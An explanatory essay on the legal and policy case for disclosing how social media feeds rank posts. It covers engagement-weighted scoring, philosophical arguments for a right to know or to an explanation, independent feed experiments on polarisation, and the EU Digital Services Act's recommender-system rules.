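# The right to know how a social media feed ranks content: legal and policy arguments

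## How a feed ranks posts and what could be disclosed

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that an app such as Instagram, TikTok or LinkedIn shows each user. On most large platforms, software selects and orders the posts differently for each person, rather than simply showing the newest first. This software is usually called a feed algorithm, or a recommender system in European Union law. The companies describe their systems in general terms and keep most details of how they work secret.

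The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, a phrase that can be read in several ways. A legal right to know more would have to specify who can demand information about how a feed is ranked and what they would receive. A teenager who wonders why the same kind of video keeps appearing needs different information from a regulator who suspects a breach of the law, so a single document describing "the algorithm" would not serve both.

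*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan, argues that feeds, like cars, are simple to understand in outline, and that secrecy about the details is a separate problem.

### From available posts to a finished feed

When someone opens the app, the software has a fraction of a second to fill the screen. It cannot score every post on the platform in that time, so it first gathers a smaller pool of candidates. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public notice updated on 29 June 2026, describes this process for posts from accounts the user follows. The system collects those posts, removes the ones that break Instagram's rules and uses a lightweight model to narrow them to about 700. It then calculates a final score for about 500.

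The early cut, which selects posts for the main ranking model, also ranks them. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026), a paper on LinkedIn's feed, describes a small model that scores tens of thousands of posts per request. It predicts clicks, long views and a combined category of likes, comments and shares, then adds the predictions together using adjustable weights. A post with a low score can therefore drop out before the main ranking model processes it.

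The system also attaches signals to each candidate. A signal is a piece of information about the post, its author or the viewer, such as the language of a caption or how often the viewer has liked the author's photos. Narayanan sorts the signals about viewers into network (whom they follow), behaviour and demographics, and considers behaviour the most important because there is so much of it. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of what comes up, leaves a record on more than half a million videos.

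Machine-learning models use these signals to predict what this viewer would do with this post, with a separate prediction for each kind of engagement. Meta's list for Instagram includes the chance that the viewer will skip the post, share it in a direct message, turn the sound on or swipe through every picture in a set. Some predictions are amounts, such as seconds of viewing time, but many are probabilities, usually small ones. According to Narayanan, people engage with under 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok.

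One more calculation turns the predictions into a single number for each post:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)**

The sum has one term for each kind of engagement, and each weight sets how much a predicted action adds to the score. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, gives this formula for Instagram's feed but notes that the version in service also multiplies some groups of terms. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the same step at LinkedIn.

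A feed's ranking depends heavily on the weights. In an invented example, two posts compete for the top of one person's feed, and the platform counts only likes and replies. A like is worth 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 5 | Score if a reply is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Post B ranks first if a reply is worth 5, but post A does if a reply is worth 1. The scores are equal when 0.10 + 0.01*w* = 0.04 + 0.03*w*, which gives a reply weight *w* of 3. Without the weights, a reader who knew that the platform used likes and replies, and knew all four predictions exactly, could not tell which post comes first.

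The weights are also easy to misread because they multiply predictions about one viewer, not the likes and replies a post has already collected. A reply weight of 5 does not mean that one actual reply counts for more than four actual likes. The term with the largest weight also does not always add the most to the score. Post A's reply term adds 0.05, half as much as its like term, because the viewer is much less likely to reply than to like the post.

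In 2018 Facebook introduced a formula for what it called meaningful social interactions, in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. The company realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Narayanan, who pieced the formula together from Facebook's descriptions and documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, thinks the original weight may have been a cause. He also suspects that the fix backfired, because comments kept a high weight and divisive posts attract comments, but he had no later documents to check this. A list of signals would not have revealed the cut, because reshares would have been on it both before and after.

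The weighted sum rarely determines the final order by itself. Sorting by score alone would tend to fill the screen with one or two favourite authors, so platforms spread authors and topics out. Suppose a rule of this kind takes a quarter off post B's score because the viewer has just seen another post by the same author. B falls from 0.19 to 0.1425, and A now comes first, although the weights have not changed. Platforms also demote posts they consider problematic without deleting them, and a small difference in the demotion can greatly change a post's reach. In a simulation by Narayanan, a 10 per cent cut in the chance of seeing a post hardly changed how far it spread, while a 20 per cent cut reduced its reach tenfold. Filters remove other posts entirely, such as duplicates or posts the viewer has already seen, before or after scoring.

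Finally, the app mixes in material from other systems. Meta's notice covers only posts from followed accounts. A separate Meta page, *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, covers suggested posts. Both pages exclude advertisements, so neither explains how the app chooses which ones to show.

### What a company could hand over

The shortest disclosure is the **goal** the system is optimised for. Companies want people to come back and see advertisements, and may also have civic aims, but these don't determine which post to show at a given moment. Engineers therefore optimise for engagement, which the software can measure after every post. The kind of engagement they choose matters. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time. Misleading thumbnails spread across the site while clicks were the goal, and a one-sentence disclosure of that goal would have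 helped viewers understand why.

A stated goal can also be too vague to be useful. Meta's notice describes Instagram as predicting what people will find "most valuable and relevant", which is compatible with almost any set of weights. The measures a company uses to accept or reject changes are more informative. Chen and colleagues judged five of the six ranking terms they studied mainly on sessions, meaning separate visits to the app. *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university centre for technology policy, asks platforms to publish the measures they use for long-term value to users and those they use to evaluate their product teams.

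Platforms most readily describe **signals**. Meta's Instagram notice lists ten predictions with some of the signals behind each, but it gives no weights and does not specify whether a prediction raises or lowers a post's position. A high chance of skipping presumably lowers it, but the notice does not confirm this. A list of signals can also mislead because software can infer facts that nobody entered. When some Netflix users complained that the service was choosing thumbnails by race, the company replied that it did not ask about race. Narayanan points out that both could be right, since viewing history contains enough information to act as a proxy for race.

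The length of a published list of signals is also a poor guide to how much personal data a model uses. LinkedIn's newest ranking model uses about 80 per cent fewer features (signals in the form a model receives them) than the one it replaced. Hertel and colleagues explain that the model now takes in up to 1,000 of a member's most recent post views, with the member's actions on each, which makes many of the summary statistics unnecessary. A published list would have shrunk by about four-fifths even though the model received a more detailed history of each person.

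Publishing the **weights** would expose trade-offs that a list of signals hides. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to publish the complete table for the whole system, but not for each user. X showed that a platform can do this when it added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site. But a table of weights goes out of date quickly. At Instagram, an automated procedure tunes the weights through live tests, and engineers can add or remove a term in the formula within hours. Each weight also depends on all the others. One term that Chen and colleagues studied raised sessions by 0.066 per cent at launch. After eight weeks of retuning around it, that gain no longer showed, although the term still increased the time people spent on the feed.

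Some systems would have no fixed table of weights to publish. *UniRec* (2026), which tests its method on logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, uses a trained model to combine the predictions. For a design like that, a disclosure law would need to require something other than "the weights", perhaps the results of standard test cases.

A company can disclose **input data** by naming categories, such as engagement history, survey answers, profile details, location and time of day, or by releasing the **raw data inputs**, which are the viewing histories and interaction logs. For example, Meta lists as one signal how many times a person tapped the reshare button in the last 28 days. The category is engagement history, and the raw input is the log with a time and a post for every tap. Checking the count would require the log, which would also reveal a great deal about the person. Without the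 formula, the log would not show how the count affected the feed.

**Source code** is the set of instructions that engineers write. It shows the steps and their order, which predictions enter the sum and which rules adjust it, but it often leaves out the numbers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited an earlier release of X's code and sorted its components by how far an outsider can inspect them. For some components, the release contains both the logic and the values. For others, it contains the logic but the company sets the values elsewhere, so a reader might learn that posts from strangers lose some of their score but not how much. Other components call a model or service that the company has not released, and a few appear only as a name. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the released code is the code that runs. A 2025 review that Bekavac and Mayer cite covered 176 studies of algorithms and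 found only one that had inspected source code directly.

**Trained models** are separate from the code that runs them. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model's predictions fit past behaviour. Even LinkedIn's lightweight early model has on the order of a million of these numbers. Machine-learning engineers call them weights too, so a demand for "the weights" could mean either a short table of values for likes and replies or an enormous file. Nobody can tell why a post ranked high by reading such a file, but an auditor who had it and suitable inputs could test the model by changing one fact about an author, holding everything else fixed, and recording whether the predicted chance of a reply changes. The auditor would need a recent copy, since LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day.

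**Experiment results** come closest to showing what a design choice does, because they measure effects that can't be worked out from the code. Platforms constantly show one version of the feed to a random group of users and compare that group with users who see another version. In one such test on Instagram, Chen and colleagues found that adding predicted viewing time to the score reduced the number of posts people saw by 0.103 per cent. When they instead added a term that compared the prediction with the post's average viewing time, the number rose by 0.773 per cent, and the feed shifted towards shorter posts and away from video.

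An experiment measures only the effects the company chose, and only for as long as the company ran it. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. For this reason, the Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent party audit them. This would still miss some harms. If a feed damages an election, it harms the comparison group too, so the two groups may look the same.

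The remaining option is to disclose **measured effects**, meaning what people actually saw, whether the platform or someone else measured it. Platforms could publish samples of their most widely seen posts or of a typical session. A study by Twitter's own researchers, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, found that in six of seven countries the feed boosted the mainstream right more than the left. A finding like this can justify an investigation even when the formula is unknown, but it doesn't identify the cause, which might be the choice of candidate posts, the weights, a later adjustment or how users behave. Narayanan attributes most such patterns to users and software together. For these patterns, disclosing both the mechanism and the measurements is much more useful than disclosing either alone.

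### Who could receive it

*Users* can receive a general notice, which describes the system for everyone, or an individual explanation, which covers one person or one post. In the example above, a general notice might state that the platform considers likes and replies. An individual explanation would show the viewer that post B came first because the predicted chance of a reply accounted for 0.15 of its 0.19 points. Few people would want an explanation for every post, but someone whose feed had filled with diet videos might want one very much.

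Information released to the *public* reaches journalists and voters, but also competitors and people who want to push their own posts up. *Researchers* can work with personal data in a secure setting, under a duty not to pass it on. *Auditors* check a company's statements against its internal records, and *regulators* can order a company to explain itself and can act on the answer. Giving a regulator a confidential copy of a trained model is far less risky than posting it on a public website, so a sound objection to publishing the model may not apply to letting a regulator inspect it.

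Engineers elsewhere in the industry can already learn a fair amount about how platforms rank posts. Narayanan observed that platform companies discuss their ranking systems openly at conferences, but that the details engineers care about differ from those that matter to users and society. The Instagram paper fits his description. Chen and colleagues print the formula, the mathematical form of six of its terms and the effect of each to a thousandth of a per cent, but their account of the experiments gives the weights only as "prod", short for production.

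## The arguments for a right to know

People use the phrase "right to know" for three different legal arrangements. In the strict sense, it means a **right held by persons**, which lets a user demand the information and take the platform to court if it refuses. Legal theorists call this a claim-right because the user's claim corresponds to a duty on the platform, as an employee's claim to wages corresponds to the employer's duty to pay them. A law can instead give the platform a **duty towards a regulator**, which decides what to ask for and what to publish. A user who wants to know more then has to persuade the regulator to ask. Under a **policy of openness**, nobody has a claim, so a company that chooses to publish its ranking weights can also stop publishing them.

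Laws can combine these arrangements. The US Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency demand records from factories, and the Freedom of Information Act lets members of the public request what the agency has collected. But an argument for one arrangement may not support another. For instance, a good reason for letting a regulator see a ranking formula may not give an individual user a right to see it.

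### Extending the right from governments to companies

The right to know began as a claim against governments. Kent Cooper, a journalist at the Associated Press, coined the phrase in 1945 for citizens' access to full and accurate news. In 1948 Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protected the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas through any media". In the United States, Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966 because federal agencies kept refusing requests from the press. The act gives anyone who asks access to federal agency records, with nine exemptions for matters such as national security and personal privacy.

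Congress extended the right to know to private companies after a disaster in Bhopal, India. In December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate escaped from an insecticide plant there. Sun (2023), in *The Right to Know Social Media Algorithms*, puts the death toll at 15,000. The plant had a very poor safety record and no evacuation plan, and the people who lived nearby did not know how dangerous it was. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires industrial facilities to report each year how much of each toxic chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures.

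Sun, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, wants to extend this line of laws to social media. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The right to know exists because it protects public interests in democratic participation, public safety and social equality.
2. Feed algorithms affect the same three interests.
3. If an interest justifies a right in one setting, it justifies the right in other settings where the interest is at stake.
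4. People therefore have a right to know how feed algorithms work, and companies have a duty to disclose a proportionate amount.

Sun supports the second premise with examples for each interest. On participation, critics claimed in 2014 that Facebook users had missed posts about the protests that gave rise to Black Lives Matter because the more viral Ice Bucket Challenge had crowded them out. On safety, parents have sued TikTok over the "blackout challenge", in which children choked themselves until they fainted. On equality, researchers could distinguish white from African American Facebook users in 95 per cent of cases using the pages they had liked, another case of behaviour acting as a proxy for race.

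Several of these examples are allegations from lawsuits or the press, and some of the research concerns something other than ranking. One study found that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The study attributed this to what people choose to share and did not examine the feed algorithm. So the second premise is plausible, but this evidence does not establish how much of the harm comes from ranking. Sun could fairly reply that the people of Bhopal also lacked proof of the danger before the leak, and that their ignorance was the problem.

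The third premise is harder to defend. Citizens can demand government records because officials act on their behalf, using powers and money that citizens supplied, whereas a social media company does not hold its power on behalf of its users. Article 19 does not settle the matter either, because a freedom to seek information does not obviously oblige a private company to provide it. Sun accepts that users of a private commercial service ordinarily have little ground to demand disclosure. Coca-Cola, for example, can keep its recipe secret. The proposed reason for treating platforms differently is that they perform "public service functions": they organise public conversation, shape opinion through personal feeds and let people take part in politics and culture.

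Newspapers also shape opinion, yet few people think readers have a legal right to know an editor's reasons for the front page. However, every reader of a newspaper sees the same front page, so critics can examine it and compare it with a rival's, while nobody else sees a given user's feed. This is a reason to treat platforms differently, but it supports disclosing what platforms show people at least as much as disclosing how they choose it.

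The 1986 act offers a firmer basis for a right to know how feeds rank content, because it does not depend on factories resembling governments. Factories have to report because they expose their neighbours to a hazard that the neighbours cannot detect. If feeds also expose people to a hazard they cannot detect, the feeds' owners may have a similar duty, whether or not they perform public functions.

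But the 1986 act requires much less than Sun wants from platforms. A factory must report how much of each chemical it releases, but it can keep its production method private. It also doesn't have to report how toxic the chemical is or how far it spreads, which Sun regards as a weakness. The closest equivalent for a feed would be a report of measured effects, such as how often the platform showed people posts that it later removed as dangerous. The act is therefore a precedent for disclosing a feed's effects, but it offers little support for disclosing the ranking formula.

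The public would learn less about a feed from simple view counts than it learns about a chemical plant from emissions figures. Toxicologists have already studied what a tonne of a known poison does, but the effects of a million views of diet videos are less settled. Platforms would therefore also have to release research on how the views affect people. Sun gives an example of such research at Facebook, where researchers found in 2018 that the platform's recommendations were feeding users increasingly divisive material, and managers shelved the work. Sun also suggests that disclosing input data would do more to address discrimination than disclosing the algorithm itself.

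Other laws come closer to requiring platforms to disclose their method. A 2018 French law requires platforms with more than 5 million users a month to publish, for content on matters of public debate, the shares of views that came directly and through recommendations or search. Those shares are an effect of the method, but the French government has also asked these platforms to explain the parameters they use and how they weight them. Chinese rules in force since March 2022 require platforms to publish the basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms of their recommendations. Food labels, another of Sun's comparisons, fall somewhere between disclosing effects and disclosing the method, since they list the ingredients but not the recipe.

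Sun describes a right that belongs to citizens, but much of the proposal consists of duties that platforms would owe to a regulator, so an individual user would gain fairly little directly. Platforms with more than 30 million US users would submit reports to the Federal Communications Commission every two years. Panels of experts and users would question company officials and recommend changes, and the commission could penalise companies that ignored them. Courts would also have a role, and Sun argues that the scheme would survive challenges based on trade secrets and free speech.

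### Informed choice

A more personal argument is that people need some idea of what a feed does to decide sensibly whether to use it, adjust its settings or leave it. Using it every day may not give them that idea. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered political posts on X for people who had agreed to take part in an experiment. Afterwards, 74.2 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. That figure overstates how many people missed a real change, because it includes control groups whose feeds had not been reordered. Stronger evidence comes from other participants, who guessed at changes that the researchers had not made.

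In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Vredenburgh makes an argument of this kind for institutions in general. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and doesn't burden anyone more than they could reasonably be asked to bear.

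The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", meaning people's ability to look after their own interests within an institution by influencing its rules, planning their lives around them and contesting mistakes. She illustrates the threat to this ability with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with so little evidence would not have known what to do with it. In her view, they need to know the rule and the reasons for it.

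She therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can judge whether it is fair. A causal explanation sets out what people can generally do to get the result they want. Both can be quite general. Vredenburgh cites Australian welfare software that spread each claimant's annual income evenly over the year and so sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without learning how the software had processed their own case. For a feed, this suggests that a good general notice could give users much of what they would get from an individual explanation.

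It is hard to give people useful explanations without costing too much. A short explanation may be too vague to use, a detailed one may be too difficult for most people, and a personal one for everybody would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules at a high level and that people have free access to experts, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. For feeds, a consumer organisation or public advice service might provide these experts.

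It is unclear whether Vredenburgh's argument covers feeds. She confines the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and she excludes low-stakes decisions. The placement of one post in one person's feed has very low stakes, and the person can close the app. A defender could argue that thousands of such decisions together matter a great deal, but that would require evidence of their combined effect.

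The argument works better for people who post. A musician or a small charity may depend on one platform to reach an audience, and would lose that audience by leaving. They could also use an explanation to change what they publish or challenge a demotion. Her reasoning thus gives people who publish for a living a stronger claim than people who only scroll, whereas campaigners usually present the scrollers' claim as the stronger one.

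Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Her objection applies to only part of how feeds rank posts. Nobody can readily explain why a large model gives one viewer a 3 per cent chance of replying to a post. But on platforms that add up weighted predictions, the company can state how much a reply counts and why it wants replies. That part of the ranking is a rule in Vredenburgh's sense, even when automated tests tune the exact number. The objection is stronger for designs such as UniRec, in which a trained model combines the predictions.

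Knowing the rule is also of limited use to someone who can't act on it. Vredenburgh argues that explaining why someone was refused welfare is useless without an appeals process. A right to know how feeds rank content would similarly need to come with settings that viewers can change and a way for people who post to contest a demotion.

### Private power

Informed choice and self-advocacy concern people who deal with the platform directly. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues for a duty to a wider audience in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, a paper for *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. His research group, MINT Research, summarises the thesis as a publicity requirement, under which people in general must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary. Opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

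The argument is that power over others is acceptable only if those who hold it have the authority to use it and follow proper procedures. Members of the community must be able to check both conditions, which they can do only if the powerful explain their decisions and the software they rely on to make them. If platforms govern what people see, they therefore have a duty to explain themselves to the public. On this view, even someone who has never opened TikTok has an interest in how it ranks political videos, because election results affect that person as well as TikTok's users.

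This argument depends mostly on the word "govern". A platform cannot fine or imprison anyone, and it may seem closer to a bookshop choosing what to put in the window. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) describes more exactly what a platform controls. Franck is a lawyer and Peitz an economist, and they write about competition between businesses.

Franck and Peitz use "recommendation power" to describe a platform's combination of two kinds of power. *Information power* is control over which options people notice and compare. *Intermediation power* comes from standing between two groups, such as sellers and buyers, when one group depends on the platform to reach the other. A platform with both steers users' choices and, in doing so, decides which businesses can reach them. A bookshop window gives its owner some information power but very little intermediation power, because publishers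 can sell through other shops.

The people affected by a ranking often cannot tell whether something is prominent because it is relevant, because somebody paid for it, or because it serves the platform's own strategy. Franck and Peitz set out sixteen categories of objective. One is the benchmark of independent advice, and the other fifteen include keeping people on the service, learning their preferences, selling advertising space and exerting ideological influence.

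A companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), shows with a simple formula how the objective changes the order. A shopping platform scores each offer as

**score = *v* − α*p***

where *v* is the platform's estimate of what the offer is worth to the user, *p* is its price and α sets how much the price counts. In an invented example, offer A is worth €100 to a buyer and costs €80, while offer B is worth €90 and costs €50. If α is 0, the platform ignores the price and A wins by 100 to 90. If α is 1, the platform ranks by what the buyer gains after paying, and B wins by 40 to 20. The buyer sees only the final order and cannot work out which rule produced it. Posts in a feed usually have no price, but their order conceals the platform's purpose in the same way.

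None of this makes ranking suspicious in itself. Franck and Peitz reject an unfiltered list as a benchmark because selecting and ordering content is part of the service. Someone could accept their whole account and still deny that platforms govern anybody, on the grounds that people choose among several apps and every publisher influences attention.

The best reply is to make the duty depend on how much people rely on a platform. If people can reach an audience only through one platform, they cannot escape its owner's power by leaving, so it makes sense for them to demand reasons. The demand is weaker when they have good alternatives. This limits the argument to a few of the largest platforms, and somebody has to measure dependence before the duty applies. It also stretches the idea of recommendation power, which Franck and Peitz developed for markets, to political and cultural speech.

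Under this argument, a company should tell the public what it wants the feed to achieve and why it makes the trade-offs it does. The company could give a flattering answer that outsiders would struggle to disprove. Franck and Peitz point out that the same recommendation practice can serve different purposes and that a difference in ranking does not reveal its cause. A regulator or auditor therefore has to compare the stated reasons with the company's internal records.

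### Public evidence

The remaining argument is that the public needs information from inside the companies. Voters and legislators have to decide whether feeds cause harm and what to do about it. To decide well, they need evidence about what ranking causes, and the companies control the systems, the data and most of the experiments. Piccardi and colleagues open their paper by stating that platforms "hold the sole power to study the effects of feed-ranking algorithms".

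The paper then describes a way to run the experiments without a platform's permission. This raises the objection that society may not need a right to inside information if outsiders can run the experiments themselves. The strength of this objection depends on what the experiments could find.

For years, large experiments had to run on a platform's own systems. *Outer Limits* (2026), a paper on research methods, describes a Meta study that altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread, and a Facebook experiment on voter turnout that involved 61 million people. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

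Three recent projects managed without such help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used X's existing choice between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it. Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted the posts X sent to a participant's computer and reordered them before they appeared. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended that technique to three platforms and five alternative rankings, three of which they chose through a competition among researchers.

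| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | X | X | Facebook, Reddit and X |
| Participants | 4,965 | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Duration | About 7 weeks in 2023 | 10 days in 2024, with changed feeds for the last 7 | Six months in 2024–25 |
| Change tested | Ranked or chronological feed | Hostile political posts moved down or up | Five rankings that favour constructive posts or news |
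| Main result | Ranking switched on: views 0.12 SD more conservative. Switched off: no significant change | Warmth towards the other party: up 2.11 degrees or down 2.48 | Polarisation index down 0.027 SD |

SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.12 SD is small. The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

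Gauthier and colleagues tested X's real algorithm rather than an alternative, so their study comes closest to answering the public's question. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

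Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The ranked feed had led participants to follow more conservative activists, and people still see posts from accounts they follow after they return to a chronological feed. This may also explain why the earlier experiment with Meta found nothing, since it only switched the ranking off. But participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, and the 24 per cent who started on the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways that the researchers did not measure.

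If the explanation is right, a user who learns how the feed works after two years of using it and then switches it off will still follow many of the accounts it introduced. Information about ranking would therefore be most useful for informed choice before someone starts using the feed.

The researchers also measured what X's algorithm promoted. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each kind of feed. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts about 3 per cent more likely, and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less likely. Gauthier and colleagues measured both a political tilt and its effect on opinion without the company's cooperation, so outsiders can learn at least something about bias without inside information.

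Their measurements do not show why the tilt exists. X might have favoured conservative posts on purpose, or its algorithm might reward engagement and conservative posts might have been more engaging. Posts in the ranked feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. The tilt could also come from the early selection of candidate posts. A regulator would probably treat a deliberate political preference very differently from a side effect, but would need the company's records to tell them apart.

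The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues isolates one kind of content. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that moving these posts down the feed cut participants' exposure to them by 91 per cent. Their warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 degrees as a result, about as much as it changes in three years of the long-term trend in the United States, though the gain could plausibly be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.06. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while they scrolled, but this did not last beyond the experiment.

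Moving hostile posts up was harder because the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts. They used hostile posts from other participants' feeds instead, and raised exposure by only 23 per cent. An outsider with a browser extension can work only with posts the platform has already sent, and cannot see which posts never reached the final list.

Stray and colleagues tested whether such changes hold up over months and on other platforms. When they pooled all five rankings, three of the ten planned outcomes changed. Polarisation fell, with the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other narrowing by about 1.5 degrees. People reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. The effects are small, but the method may understate them. The extension worked only on computers,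 so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feed. The researchers also expect a larger effect if a platform changed the ranking for everybody, because people who post would adapt to it, but an outside experiment cannot test this.

Such experiments also have drawbacks that platforms' internal data might avoid. They depend on recruiting and keeping volunteers. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for Stray and colleagues, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey. Some methods also affect people who never agreed to take part. *Outer Limits* cites an unauthorised experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where researchers posted AI-generated comments without telling the community. It also notes that platforms have increasingly restricted the data connections that independent researchers used to rely on.

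An experiment run with a platform's cooperation shows how inside access can help explain a result. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of the recommendations a person received. Total use rose by about 2 per cent that week, and use at night by nearly 15 per cent. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks because the recommender system itself had adapted to the change. The same may have happened in the experiments run from outside, but those researchers could not examine the system to check.

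Inside access would leave some problems unsolved. Franck and Peitz warn that a comparison of ranking rules can mislead if it assumes that businesses behave the same under each one. Once businesses adjust their prices or decide whether to join the platform, a rule that looked harmful may turn out to be beneficial, or the reverse. Cooperation with a platform can also make people doubt the results, which is one reason Gauthier and colleagues valued their independence from X. However, working independently meant that they had a smaller sample and had to trust most participants' own reports of which feed they had used.

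The need for public evidence therefore strongly supports letting independent researchers use platform logs, see the results of past tests and run new ones. It is a much weaker reason to send every user the ranking formula, since society can learn from evidence that only a few qualified people have examined. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm in the middle of a study without the researchers knowing. A dated public record of major changes would let researchers check for this, and would cost companies very little.

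## What platforms must tell their users in the European Union

The European Union has already turned part of the argument from informed choice into law. Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to tell users how their recommender systems choose and order content. Article 38 also requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. The largest platforms came under these rules in August 2023. The act began to apply to all online intermediaries on 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Article 27 exempts most firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover.

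Both articles impose duties on platforms but do not expressly give users a right. In 2025, however, a Dutch digital rights group persuaded a judge to order Meta to comply with these duties, so they can work much like an individual right.

### The wording of Article 27

Article 27 has three paragraphs, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Recommender system transparency*. Paragraph 1 requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language". They must also describe any options users have to change or influence those parameters. Here "parameters" means something closer to criteria, such as how often the viewer has liked the author's posts, than to the numbers inside a trained model, which machine-learning engineers also call parameters.

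Paragraph 2 requires the description to explain "why certain information is suggested". The description must include at least the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what the system suggests, and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters".

The DSA does not define "most significant". In the earlier example of two posts, a reply had the larger weight, but the chance of a like added more to post A's score. A platform could call either the more significant criterion, depending on whether it looked at the weights or at how much each term usually adds to the score. The most significant criterion may also differ between viewers.

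The second requirement has caused more disagreement about how much platforms must reveal. In *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), the law firm Freshfields reads the article as not requiring platforms to disclose every parameter or how they weight each one. Freshfields is right that platforms need not disclose numerical weights, since the article never mentions numbers. But a platform can hardly explain why replies matter more than likes without revealing that they do, so the text seems to require at least a rough order of importance.

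Users who know only the rough order of the signals' weights cannot always tell which post will rank first. In the same example, post B came first when a reply was worth five times as much as a like, but post A would come first if a reply were worth only twice as much. A notice stating that replies count for more than likes would be accurate in both cases. Such a notice also would not have shown Facebook's cut to its reshare weight, since reshares still counted for more than likes afterwards.

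Under paragraph 3 of Article 27, a platform that has several options for ordering content must let users select and change their preferred option "at any time". The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the ranking takes place, so a setting buried in an account menu would not be enough. A medium-sized platform with only one ranking system does not have to build a second and can comply with Article 27 by describing the one it has.

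### The option without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to provide at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems, as Golunova explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (2025). An app with a main feed, a section for short videos and ranked comments may therefore need three such options.

The DSA uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Freshfields interprets the non-profiling option as one that does not use personal data to infer anything about users beyond what they entered themselves. On that reading, a platform can still use the list of accounts someone follows and show their posts newest first. It could also show everyone in a country the same popular videos. The rule does not require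 a chronological feed, although campaigners and courts often discuss it as if it did.

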